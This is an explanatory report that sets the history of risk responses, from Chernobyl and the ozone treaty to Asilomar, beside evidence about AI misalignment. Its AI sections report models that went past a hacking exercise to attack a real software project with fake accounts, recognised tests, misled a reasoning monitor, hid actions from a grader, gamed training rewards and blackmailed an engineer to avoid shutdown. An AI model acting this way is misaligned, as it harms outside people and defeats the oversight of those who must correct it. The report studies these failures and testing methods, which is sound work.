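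DeLeo and colleagues tested whether COVID-19 was a focusing event. It met only some of the criteria. It was rare and very harmful, but it was less sudden than an earthquake, it struck the whole world, and officials knew about it before the public did. It still dominated the agenda. The researchers counted mentions of new diseases in The New York Times and the Congressional Record from 1995 to 2020, and no earlier outbreak had a comparable effect. Congress passed 11 laws in response between March and August 2020, including a $2 trillion relief package. All of them dealt with the immediate emergency, and none reorganised the government to prevent another pandemic. The study covers only the first months of the pandemic, but it shows how a crisis can dominate politics and leave little time for prevention.

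The size of the response also depends only loosely on the amount of harm. *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collects cases from other technologies. They include Dolly the cloned sheep, whose birth hurt nobody, and mad cow disease, which people caught from cattle fed infected meat-and-bone meal. Neither had much to do with genetically modified crops, yet European opposition to those crops rose sharply in the years that followed. Germany decided to close all its nuclear reactors after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, where radiation may eventually cause about 130 cancer deaths. COVID-19 killed millions of people and may have come from a laboratory, but AI Impacts judged in 2023 that it had led to no significant change in the rules for research on dangerous viruses.

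### Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and COVID-19

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after equipment failed and operators made mistakes. Very little radiation escaped, but officials contradicted one another and about 140,000 people left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened in cinemas 12 days before the accident.

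A presidential commission investigated the Three Mile Island accident, and the US regulator tightened its rules on operator training and emergency planning. American power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspected their plants and compared their performance. Other governments studied the accident but signed no treaty. The radiation had not crossed a border, and the United States could correct the failures at home. American companies had already cancelled many planned reactors before the accident, so it mostly reinforced an existing trend away from building them.

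On 26 April 1986, an explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine spread radioactive material across much of Europe. The Soviet government said nothing until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later and Sweden demanded an explanation. No treaty had required the Soviet Union to warn its neighbours.

Governments filled that gap in five months by adopting two conventions in September 1986. One requires countries to report accidents that could send radiation across a border, and the other sets terms for emergency help. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) drafted both. It already employed nuclear experts and treaty lawyers, and the Soviet Union and its Western rivals were all members. By comparison, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a far bigger treaty, took nine years to negotiate.

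Governments agreed on the conventions quickly, partly because they required little. Neither set safety standards for reactors, and governments did not adopt a treaty on that subject until 1994. But Chernobyl also led nuclear operators around the world to create an association modelled on the American institute set up after Three Mile Island, with similar inspections by fellow operators. This supports the idea that experience accumulates, since the second accident gave operators everywhere a reason to use a method developed after the first.

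COVID-19 did far more harm than Chernobyl, and an international agency for health, the WHO, already existed. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, its members revised the International Health Regulations in 2005 to strengthen their duty to report dangerous outbreaks. The Ebola epidemic of 2014 led to more calls for cooperation but no new treaty. In December 2021 governments agreed to negotiate a treaty on pandemics, and they adopted a text in 2025. The text has no means of enforcement and left unresolved how countries would share dangerous pathogens, and the United States stayed out.

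Scientists cooperated much better than governments and produced effective COVID-19 vaccines within a year. But rich countries bought most of the early doses, and COVAX, the scheme for sharing vaccines fairly, fell short of its aims. Nobody could seriously dispute which reactor had exploded at Chernobyl in 1986, but governments argued over whether COVID-19 came from an animal or a laboratory, and that argument became part of the rivalry between the United States and China.

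### Five conditions for an international agreement

Comparing these cases with the ozone treaty suggests that an alarm is more likely to lead to an international agreement when an institution that governments trust already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, the main governments have compatible interests, and a workable solution is available.

Chernobyl met all five conditions. Three Mile Island had a clear cause and workable solutions, but it did no harm abroad that would have given other governments a reason to negotiate. COVID-19 did harm worldwide and a relevant institution already existed, but there was no agreed cause and governments' interests conflicted. Fukushima fits the pattern less well, because it had a clear cause and experts gave it the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, yet it led only to a voluntary action plan. This may be because the earlier treaties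 had left less to negotiate.

The Montreal Protocol shows that the conditions are not strict requirements. Governments signed it before the cause of the ozone hole was proven and before any large factory was making the main substitute for CFCs. A well-supported cause and a solution that companies could expect to develop were enough for limited controls.

Compatible interests are also hard to judge independently of the result, because it is easy to infer them from whether governments signed a treaty. Before 1987, few observers would have expected the Reagan administration, which disliked regulation, to press for strong limits on CFCs.

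A few cases can't show which conditions matter most. Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and these cases cover only a handful. Since Chernobyl met all five, it can't show whether four would have been enough.

### Six dangers compared

The table applies the report's five questions to the four main cases and to climate change and pandemics, where progress has been weaker. The last two columns give the number of years from the first credible warning.

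| Danger and first credible warning | Measured? | Cause known? | Remedy shown to work? | Duty, money and reason to act? | Would failure be noticed? | Years to binding or funded action | Years to a demonstrated remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact, 1980 | Mostly, for the largest | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | 18 (NASA's search goal, 1998) | 42 (DART, 2022) |
| Ozone loss, 1974 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but monitoring is shrinking | 13 (Montreal Protocol, 1987) | About 26 (chlorine over Antarctica begins to fall) |
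| Smallpox, known for centuries | Yes | Well enough | Yes | Yes, from 1967 | Yes | 171 after the vaccine (1967 campaign) | Vaccine came first (1796) |
| Nuclear weapon accidents, 1958 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes, after long delays | Partly | 10 (numerical limits, 1968) | 14 (safer design, 1972) |
| Climate change, 1979 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Weakly | Yes | 18 (Kyoto Protocol, 1997) | Not yet at world scale |
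| Pandemics, 2003 | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | 2 (health regulations, 2005) | 17 (COVID-19 vaccines, 2020) |

The dates used to measure these waits are debatable. The count for climate change starts in 1979, when a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney told the US National Academy of Sciences that doubling carbon dioxide would probably warm the world by 1.5 to 4.5°C. Starting in 1896, when the chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated a warming effect, would make the wait for a binding treaty 101 years instead of 18. For pandemics, the influenza of 1918 was surely a credible warning too. For ozone, counting the American ban on CFC spray cans as the first action would cut the wait from 13 years to four.

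Even so, a quick first step is a poor predictor of eventual control. Governments strengthened the rules on reporting outbreaks within two years of SARS, but were still badly prepared for COVID-19. By the dates used here, they took as long to act on asteroids as on climate change.

Climate change is the most useful contrast because scientists have measured it closely and know its cause. Cutting emissions is difficult because the result depends on the combined efforts of all countries, and because it means replacing fuels that the whole economy depends on. Climate change also hasn't produced one clear alarm. Scientists can say that warming made a particular flood or heatwave more likely, but they usually can't say that it wouldn't have happened without warming. AI Impacts found mixed evidence that extreme weather makes people more concerned about the climate, and even less clear evidence that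 it changes policy.

### What a few successes can prove

The four main cases are famous largely because they turned out well, so it is easy to mistake a common feature for a decisive one. Suppose 100 alarms sound, 10 lead to lasting action, and a remedy was ready in all 10. A historian who studied only those 10 might conclude that a ready remedy is decisive, without knowing how often one was also ready in the other 90.

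Suppose 10 out of 100 alarms led to action, and a remedy was ready in all 10 cases. If a remedy was also ready in 80 of the 90 failures, then 90 alarms had a remedy and 10 of them led to action, a success rate of 11 per cent. If a remedy was ready in only 10 of the failures, the success rate with a remedy was 10 out of 20, or 50 per cent. The successes are the same in both cases, so we need to study the failures to learn how much a ready remedy helps. Failures are harder to find, because an alarm that nobody acted on may leave little record, and no historians would be left to study a catastrophe that ended civilisation.

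Historians also know the result before they name the conditions. If Congress had kept the SRAM in service after 1990, someone could have credited the military's influence just as confidently. Each danger also has only one history, so nobody can rerun the 1980s without the ozone hole to see whether governments would still have signed the Montreal Protocol.

Comparing similar cases reduces these problems. WHO ran campaigns against smallpox and malaria in the same years, so differences between the diseases explain the different results more convincingly than anything about the agency does. Setting the criteria first and then searching for cases that meet them, including failures, also helps.

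### The search for early action

AI Impacts tried this second approach because of doubts about whether AI safety work can succeed. That work means preparing years ahead for a new kind of danger, while experts disagree and there are few chances to learn from mistakes. Few successful efforts in history seem to have had all these features. In *Examples of early action on risks*, AI Impacts asks whether this is because such efforts usually fail or because people seldom try them.

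The page describes only four examples. One is H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, which imagined atomic bombs, and the other three are the work of the physicist Leó Szilárd. In 1934, before anyone had discovered nuclear fission, Szilárd patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction, and in 1936 he persuaded the British Admiralty to keep the patent secret. Leading British physicists thought his scheme unworkable. According to Physics Today (1976), they were right about the mechanisms he was considering.

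In a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI safety, Katja Grace examined Szilárd's efforts. The summary in MIRI's *New report* (2015) credits him with several important, correct predictions, including that a chain reaction could produce a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones. His influence is much less certain. The patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military in it.

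In 1939 and 1940 Szilárd persuaded many physicists not to publish sensitive results. But the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused to hold back a paper on the neutrons released by fission, and several governments began nuclear programmes after it appeared. Grace thinks the secrecy probably slowed the German project somewhat, although that project fell far behind the American one for other reasons. Szilárd and Albert Einstein also alerted President Roosevelt in 1939, but the committee Roosevelt set up doesn't seem to have caused the later rush to build the bomb. Szilárd is therefore a good example of foresight, though it is doubtful whether his efforts succeeded.

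AI Impacts later looked for more cases in its *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020). Rick Korzekwa spent about half an hour on each of 20 leads and scored them from 0 to 10 on seven criteria, including how novel and severe the threat was, how complex a prediction the solution needed, and how little feedback people got while working on it. About two-thirds of the total weight went to how many years in advance people acted (20 out of 44) and how little feedback they got (10 out of 44).

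Szilárd, included for comparison, scored 7.24. None of the new cases scored higher, and their average was 5.6. AI Impacts concluded that it had found no clear examples, though it considered six leads promising, including efforts to protect power grids from solar storms and to develop encryption that quantum computers can't break. The hotline between Moscow and Washington scored only 3.9, because the two governments set it up in response to a danger they already faced.

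These scores are too rough for small differences to mean anything, because Korzekwa's high estimate for a case was on average 80 per cent above the low one. The top new case, at 7.11, was Alexander Fleming's warning in 1945 that careless use of penicillin would breed resistant bacteria. Doctors were already finding resistant infections by then, and Edward Abraham and Ernst Chain had described a bacterial enzyme that destroys penicillin in 1940. Fleming's warning was useful, but it was less prescient than the survey suggests, because the survey dates the first resistant bacteria to more than 20 years after he gave it.

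The cases averaged 3.8 for lack of feedback, on a scale where 10 means almost no chance to learn along the way, and none scored above 7. Even the Swiss, who fortified their mountains against an invasion that never came, could learn from other countries' wars. AI Impacts suggests that feedback may be so common that people working on AI will get it too, or that AI may be a rare exception in which people could not recover from the first serious failure.

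### Action without a disaster

Governments and scientists sometimes act on a new danger before it has killed anyone. The best-known example is the conference on genetic engineering at Asilomar, in California. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) examined how far the meeting can serve as a model.

In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg joined DNA from a virus that causes cancer in animals to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He planned to put the combined DNA into living bacteria, but gave up the experiment after another scientist, Robert Pollack, objected that the bacteria might spread cancer. The following year, researchers announced a much easier way to combine DNA, so many more laboratories could do such experiments.

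In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to pause the riskiest kinds of recombinant DNA experiments, and all of them did. The Asilomar conference of February 1975 ended the pause and recommended stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments, with some remaining off limits. The US National Institutes of Health made the resulting rules a condition of its funding, and companies followed them voluntarily.

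Several conditions helped the scientists act without an accident to force them. The danger was immediate, since laboratories were ready to do the experiments. The field was small, many of its leading figures supported the pause, and few companies had money at stake. Scientists also feared that politicians would regulate them if they didn't regulate themselves. On the last night a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained that they could be sued if their experiments hurt anyone, which frightened many of them into agreeing on rules.

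The feared dangers turned out to be close to nil, so nobody knows whether the precautions would have worked. The main actions achieved their immediate aims, but Grace points out that this is unsurprising, since they were picked afterwards for their importance. It is also unclear whether the scientists would have accepted a permanent halt. Several participants noticed that people tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were risky.

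Other actions taken without a disaster to prompt them also required fairly little sacrifice. Americans could easily do without the CFC spray cans that their government banned in 1978. Governments agreed in 1967 not to station nuclear weapons in space, when none of them yet depended on having any there. The year 2000 problem was that old software could misread the new date. Programmers fixed it before it could do widespread damage, but they knew both the fault and the deadline.

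The Montreal Protocol is stronger evidence that governments can act without a disaster, because it committed them to restricting a valuable product before anyone could attribute a death to the ozone hole. The comet that hit Jupiter in 1994 also helped the case for asteroid surveys without hurting anybody. In both cases, people could see that a danger they had known only from calculations was real.

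## Signs for AI: can misalignment be detected and explained?

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google and a British government institute disclosed that AI models had broken into real computer systems or tried to, mostly during security tests. Like the comet that hit Jupiter, these incidents made a danger visible, but they did not show how often or why AI models will misbehave in ordinary use.

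Detecting and explaining AI misalignment would require a measurement that predicts how a model will act, an estimate of what testing misses, and an account of what causes misalignment.

| What people need | Observable sign of success | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A measurement that predicts conduct in real use | Developers publish expected failure rates before release, and records of use later match them | Not achieved. Tests have exposed bad tendencies in some models and missed them in others |
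| An estimate of what testing misses | Auditors find a known share of faults that someone else has planted | Small trials only |
| A causal account | Researchers change a suspected cause in a leading model, and its conduct changes as they predicted | Partial results, with several causes still in contention |

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explains that alignment is harder to measure than ability because a test has to show whether a model will misbehave when it gets the chance, rather than just what it can do.

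### An attack on a real software project

In July 2026 AISI gave hacking exercises to Claude Mythos 5, a model made by the American company Anthropic. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately ran the exercises with internet access and without the model's usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

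In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says no real-world harm resulted. UK AISI reported that it found out through ordinary network security monitoring, which flagged data leaving through an anonymity network on 28 July. Staff then read what the model had been doing.

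The model's written reasoning had described the maintainer as a character in the exercise. If that was an honest mistake, better evidence should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this for AISI by replaying the incident. During a long task, a model periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from there. The researchers went back to the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another AI system simulated the internet so that nothing reached anyone real. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack would harm a real person.

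With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. But it kept attacking in every replay, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

Five of the six other models in this comparison also often continued the attack in situations where they answered that it would harm a real person. The gap between answers and actions depended partly on what the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in three of the seven models.

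Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. One was that the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Another was that the date was 2026, although Anthropic had released the model that June. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which favoured carrying on, and they call this "motivated reasoning". They acknowledge that they relied heavily on the model's own statements, which nobody can fully verify.

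### Tests that a model can recognise

To see whether the attack was an isolated case, the same researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, two to five times each. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given for stopping in other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
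| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
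| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's attack rate of zero is less reassuring than it looks, because the model mostly stopped when it ran into difficulties. A more capable model with the same tendencies might have continued. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's later models attacked more often, and that AISI discovered this about GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Testing can therefore expose a tendency in advance, but a rate measured with the safeguards off does not predict how often a model would attack in ordinary use.

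Anthropic's models did much better on alignment tests after Mythos 5, but they also became better at recognising the tests. This ability, called evaluation awareness, can change how a model behaves. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs, and its successors did so much more often. AISI therefore could not say whether the successors were better aligned or had just recognised the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation matters more.

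GPT-6 Astra complicates the results in the opposite direction. In 89 per cent of runs, its reasoning correctly stated that the results it was getting were fabricated, and it might have behaved better if it had taken them for real. A model may behave unusually well when it recognises an alignment test, but unusually badly when it treats its surroundings as fake. Testers still can't ignore bad conduct whenever a model calls its surroundings simulated, because Mythos 5 did that while attacking a real person. OpenAI has found similar statements in 0.76 per cent of its internal use of a model, where the work was real.

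The main difference between measuring AI models and measuring asteroids is that a model may act differently when it recognises a test. Asteroid 2024 YR4 followed the same path whether or not a telescope was pointing at it, so every new observation improved the forecast. If a model changes its behaviour during a test, running the same test thousands more times only repeats the error.

Developers have struggled for more than a year with models that recognise tests. In October 2025 Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5. The model remarked so often that it was being tested that the company did not trust the results to represent real situations, according to a passage that Willison (2025) quotes. Upstox reported that Claude Opus 4.6 generally behaved somewhat better when it suspected a test, though Anthropic thought its tests could still reveal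 important problems because it combined them with other evidence. The next model, Mythos Preview, appeared to recognise tests even more often, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*.

### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Even a model that never recognises a test could fail too rarely for testers to notice. If a model fails each task with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that it passes 3,000 tests in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5 per cent when *p* is 0.1 per cent. After 3,000 tests without a failure, testers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. As a rule of thumb, when no test fails, the upper limit on the failure rate at this confidence level is 3 divided by the number of tests.

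A model that fails once in a million tasks would pass all 3,000 tests 99.7 per cent of the time, but over a billion tasks it would fail about a thousand times. A thousand rude emails would be a nuisance, but a thousand attacks on computer systems could be a disaster. To show that the failure rate was below one in a million, testers would need about three million tests without a failure, as many as they would need to show the same for a nuclear weapon.

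The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. If the model recognises 90 per cent of the tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 300 are informative, and the limit rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent. If it recognises all of them, the tests set no limit on how often it misbehaves elsewhere.

Claude Opus 5.5 made no attempt to deliver malicious code in 300 runs, which at best puts its rate in such exercises below 1 per cent. The true upper limit is higher, because the runs were not fully independent (100 scenarios were each run three times) and the model may have recognised many of the scenarios as tests.

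Monitoring a model's actual work avoids part of the problem. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, by hugobowne, summarises Anthropic's published monitoring results for Mythos Preview, which found clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 0.0002 per cent of its outputs. That rate would still allow up to 2,000 cases in a billion outputs, and it excludes any dishonesty the monitoring failed to detect.

Some tests exaggerate the danger instead. After the incidents, Anthropic built its own simulated hacking exercises in which the only solution was forbidden and an AI auditor tried to draw out bad behaviour. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent. AISI's figure for Mythos 5.1 was about a hundred times lower. Anthropic counted more kinds of harm, including faking an identity, so the figures don't contradict each other. But neither figure shows how Mythos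 5.1 would behave in an ordinary office.

### Estimating what a search has missed

Anthropic has also searched its records for incidents it had overlooked. In July 2026 it scanned about 141,000 transcripts and reported three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems. In August, staff gathering transcripts for an outside investigator found a fourth case, from January. In September Anthropic described a wider search of 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

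As with asteroid surveys, finding all four known cases again is encouraging, but four is a very small sample. A search that catches 47 per cent of incidents would find all four about 5 per cent of the time, since 0.47⁴ is about 0.05. Conspicuous incidents, like bright asteroids, are also easier to find, so the search probably looks more complete than it is.

None of Anthropic's checks before release had detected misalignment this severe. The company had never tested a model on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained conflicting evidence about whether it was real.

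Less serious incidents can also go unnoticed. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes several involving real websites, some run by American government agencies. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, reached restricted data without the required payment or credentials, and got around limits on their own tools. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. But in one case, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip went to spam, and Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A more harmful action might have attracted attention sooner, but only if someone outside the company noticed the harm.

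Planting faults and counting how many auditors find is a better way to estimate what they miss. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which failed, could not examine the model's internal workings or training data. One planted fault is far too few to give a detection rate for the many kinds of misalignment that might exist.

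Without such a rate, a search that finds nothing is hard to interpret. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. It found no confirmed cases, although two of the models often refused to help with the research. The result could mean that sabotage is rare or that the tests are bad at revealing it.

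### Reading a model's internal states

A model's written reasoning can also mislead the people and software that monitor it. Anthropic tested whether a monitor that reads this reasoning would catch the three incidents the company had studied most closely. The monitor caught two but would have missed the third, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real.

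Interpretability research tries to avoid this problem by examining activations, the numbers a model computes while producing each word. Anthropic used two tools on the Mythos 5 transcript. One turns activations into a paragraph of ordinary language, and the other measures how closely they resemble the activations that usually come before a particular word.

During 234 actions, the model explicitly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. For 44 of these actions, or 19 per cent, the paragraph tool's output indicated that its surroundings were real. The word tool found signs of uncertainty at 11.6 per cent of positions in sentences that described a simulation, compared with 8.2 per cent in similar text. Anthropic considers this only weak evidence that the model's statements did not reflect its internal state, because the paragraph tool sometimes produces false information and the difference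 found by the word tool is small.

IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a more striking case, in which Mythos Preview reasoned internally during training about how to hide its actions from the grader but wrote nothing about this in its notes. Ozone researchers could check a satellite against instruments on the ground, but nobody has an independent reading of a model's internal state against which to check a tool for detecting such cases. Researchers could instead test the tool on many models in which they had planted faults.

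For now, experiments on behaviour give clearer results. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately, the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement for only about 1 per cent of its actions. It could recognise the evidence, but what it had already written and done influenced its interpretation.

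The timing of reminders also mattered. The model stopped in 90 per cent of replays when Anthropic reminded it of the limits of its task immediately before its next action, but in 40 per cent when the reminder came three turns earlier. This may help explain why AISI's 16 additions had so little effect, since they were in a summary of earlier work and the model then continued for many turns.

Researchers could also use internal readings to find out why Anthropic's newer models did so well in AISI's exercises. They would weaken the activations associated with being tested and rerun the exercises. If Opus 5.5 still made almost no attacks, better alignment would more likely explain its record. If the attacks returned, that record would have depended on recognising the test. Anthropic tried a version of this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and the model behaved somewhat worse in some tests.

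### Competing explanations

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI models on human feedback, blames misalignment on the way developers reward models. According to Forbes Australia, he argued at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. On this view, more capable models are more dangerous because they can find more ways to get a high score without doing what people wanted.

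Experiments show that training of this kind can cause wider misbehaviour. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a study from November 2025 in which Anthropic trained an experimental model on real coding tasks. The model began hiding its intentions and sabotaging safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do either. In 2026 Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that encouraged cheating. It attacked an outside company in 38 per cent of runs of a simplified simulation, while eight ordinary Claude models never did.

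These results don't prove that cheating in training caused the real incidents. When Anthropic looked for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, it found examples in training records. These should have become more common during training if it had directly rewarded the habit, but they did not. The company found no single root cause. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, but they had no access to the training data and describe their evidence as indirect.

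Other evidence points to the text that models learn from before any reward-based training. Earlier Claude models threatened blackmail in test scenarios. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic traced this to internet text portraying AI as evil and intent on preserving itself. Blockport's *Anthropic* adds that the company considered whether later training had rewarded the behaviour, but concluded that the tendency mostly predated that training and that safety training had failed to remove it.

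Both explanations could be right, each about different behaviour. A blackmail scenario resembles a story about a villainous computer, so it makes sense that stories would influence how a model responds. An attack that continues for hours because an exercise has no permitted solution looks more like the result of too much training to finish tasks. AISI also raises the possibility that alignment training works when a model answers questions but carries over poorly to long, difficult tasks. That would explain why Mythos 5 could describe the attack as harmful and still carry it out.

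An experiment could separate the effects of rewards from those of training text. Researchers would train four copies of a model, two on ordinary text and two on text without stories of hostile AI. In each pair, one copy would be rewarded by graders that are easy to cheat and the other by graders that are hard to cheat.

| Training text | Graders | If gaming the grader is the cause | If the text is the cause |
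|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Hard to cheat | Little misbehaviour | Much misbehaviour |
| Ordinary | Easy to cheat | Much misbehaviour | Much misbehaviour |
| No hostile-AI stories | Hard to cheat | Little misbehaviour | Little misbehaviour |
| No hostile-AI stories | Easy to cheat | Much misbehaviour | Little misbehaviour |

The two explanations predict opposite results in the top and bottom rows, so those rows are the most useful for telling them apart. Rival theories of the ozone hole likewise predicted opposite results for gases over Antarctica. To test AISI's suggestion, researchers could give some copies of a model alignment training only in conversation and others the same amount in long tasks.

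Training several copies of a leading model from scratch would be very expensive, so researchers would probably use smaller models, which may not behave the same way. The experiment would also need tests the models did not recognise as tests. If a copy trained with graders it could cheat learned to spot tests as well as to misbehave, that copy might look better aligned than the others.

### Is there a global danger to detect?

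Some experts doubt that misalignment could cause a global catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly, but over decades. They expect organisations to adopt AI slowly wherever mistakes are dangerous. They also argue that safety need not depend on alignment, because people can limit what a system has access to, monitor it and build in ways to stop it. In their view, a system that badly misinterpreted its instructions would fail in minor jobs first, so nobody would put it in charge of anything vital. They worry more that attempts to prevent a speculative catastrophe would concentrate control of AI in a few hands.

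Christiano, by contrast, told the Toronto audience that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. People who share this concern doubt that giving AI minor jobs will reveal misalignment, because a capable model might behave well until it was too powerful for people to correct. They also expect competition to push companies into giving AI systems more freedom before anyone has shown that the systems are reliable.

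More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, contributed to the second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026. They agreed that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes dangerous abilities easier to miss. They judged that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed to escape human control but were improving in relevant ways. The report also recorded wide disagreement about how likely a loss of control was.

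The incidents that followed support parts of both views. Anthropic believes that the four it investigated would not have happened if the exercises had been properly cut off from the internet. In each one, a single model pursued its assigned task and did not try to hide its actions. Ordinary filters would have blocked the three that Anthropic studied closely. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that people can control AI by means other than alignment. But the models kept going for 10 to 34 hours, testing before release gave no warning, and one model's reasoning misled a monitor. If a more capable model had more freedom, these kinds of failure would matter most.

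If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, failures should keep appearing first in low-stakes work, and companies should be able to fix them before giving AI systems more responsibility. Those who expect a loss of control predict that test results will improve while models get better at recognising tests, and that serious failures in real use will then come as a surprise. Better test results would fit both predictions. Comparing failure rates in real use with forecasts made before release would be more informative, though a run of accurate forecasts could not rule out a first catastrophic failure.

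## Signs for AI: is there a remedy that keeps working?

Before DART hit its asteroid, NASA had decided how large a change in orbit would count as success. During the smallpox campaign, laboratories in Canada and the Netherlands tested vaccine that other countries had made. A comparable remedy for misalignment would have a standard of success set in advance and tests by outsiders, and it would still work on stronger models and in unfamiliar situations. Some methods work well on particular problems, but nobody has shown that any of them meets all these conditions.

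### Teaching a model the reasons

In 2025 Anthropic tested AI models on fictional dilemmas, including one in which a model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in up to 96 per cent of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. In a longer paper with the same title, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would stop such behaviour, working mainly with older models. One of these, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in an average of 22 per cent of runs across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

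They first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted a very similar temptation, but misbehaviour fell only to 15 per cent. They then had Claude write new examples under added instructions, such as to be honest and open, and deleted those instructions before training. The AI in the new examples still resisted, but it was more likely to explain its ethical reasons. Misbehaviour fell to about 3 per cent.

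The most efficient training used conversations in which a person, rather than the AI, faced a difficult choice and asked for advice, and the AI gave a careful answer. The table gives the amount of training text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Extra training | Million tokens | Misbehaviour in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of resisting a similar temptation | 30 | 15% |
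| Similar examples with ethical reasoning | about 29 | about 3% |
| A larger set of the examples with reasoning | 85 | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 | about 1% |

Training on the advice conversations worked as well as training on 28 times as much test-like text, and the resulting model also did best on a broader automated audit. Training on test-like text had not reduced misbehaviour in separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider it risky because it removes little of the misalignment and makes what remains harder to detect. Anthropic had used this kind of training on two released models. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, almost stopped blackmailing people in tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than later models such as Opus 4.5.

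The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories of AIs behaving well, few of which were about blackmail. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. Later training with rewards did not undo the benefits of such documents, but the researchers chose to reward harmless behaviour, so this was a fairly easy test. They don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

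### How far good behaviour carries over

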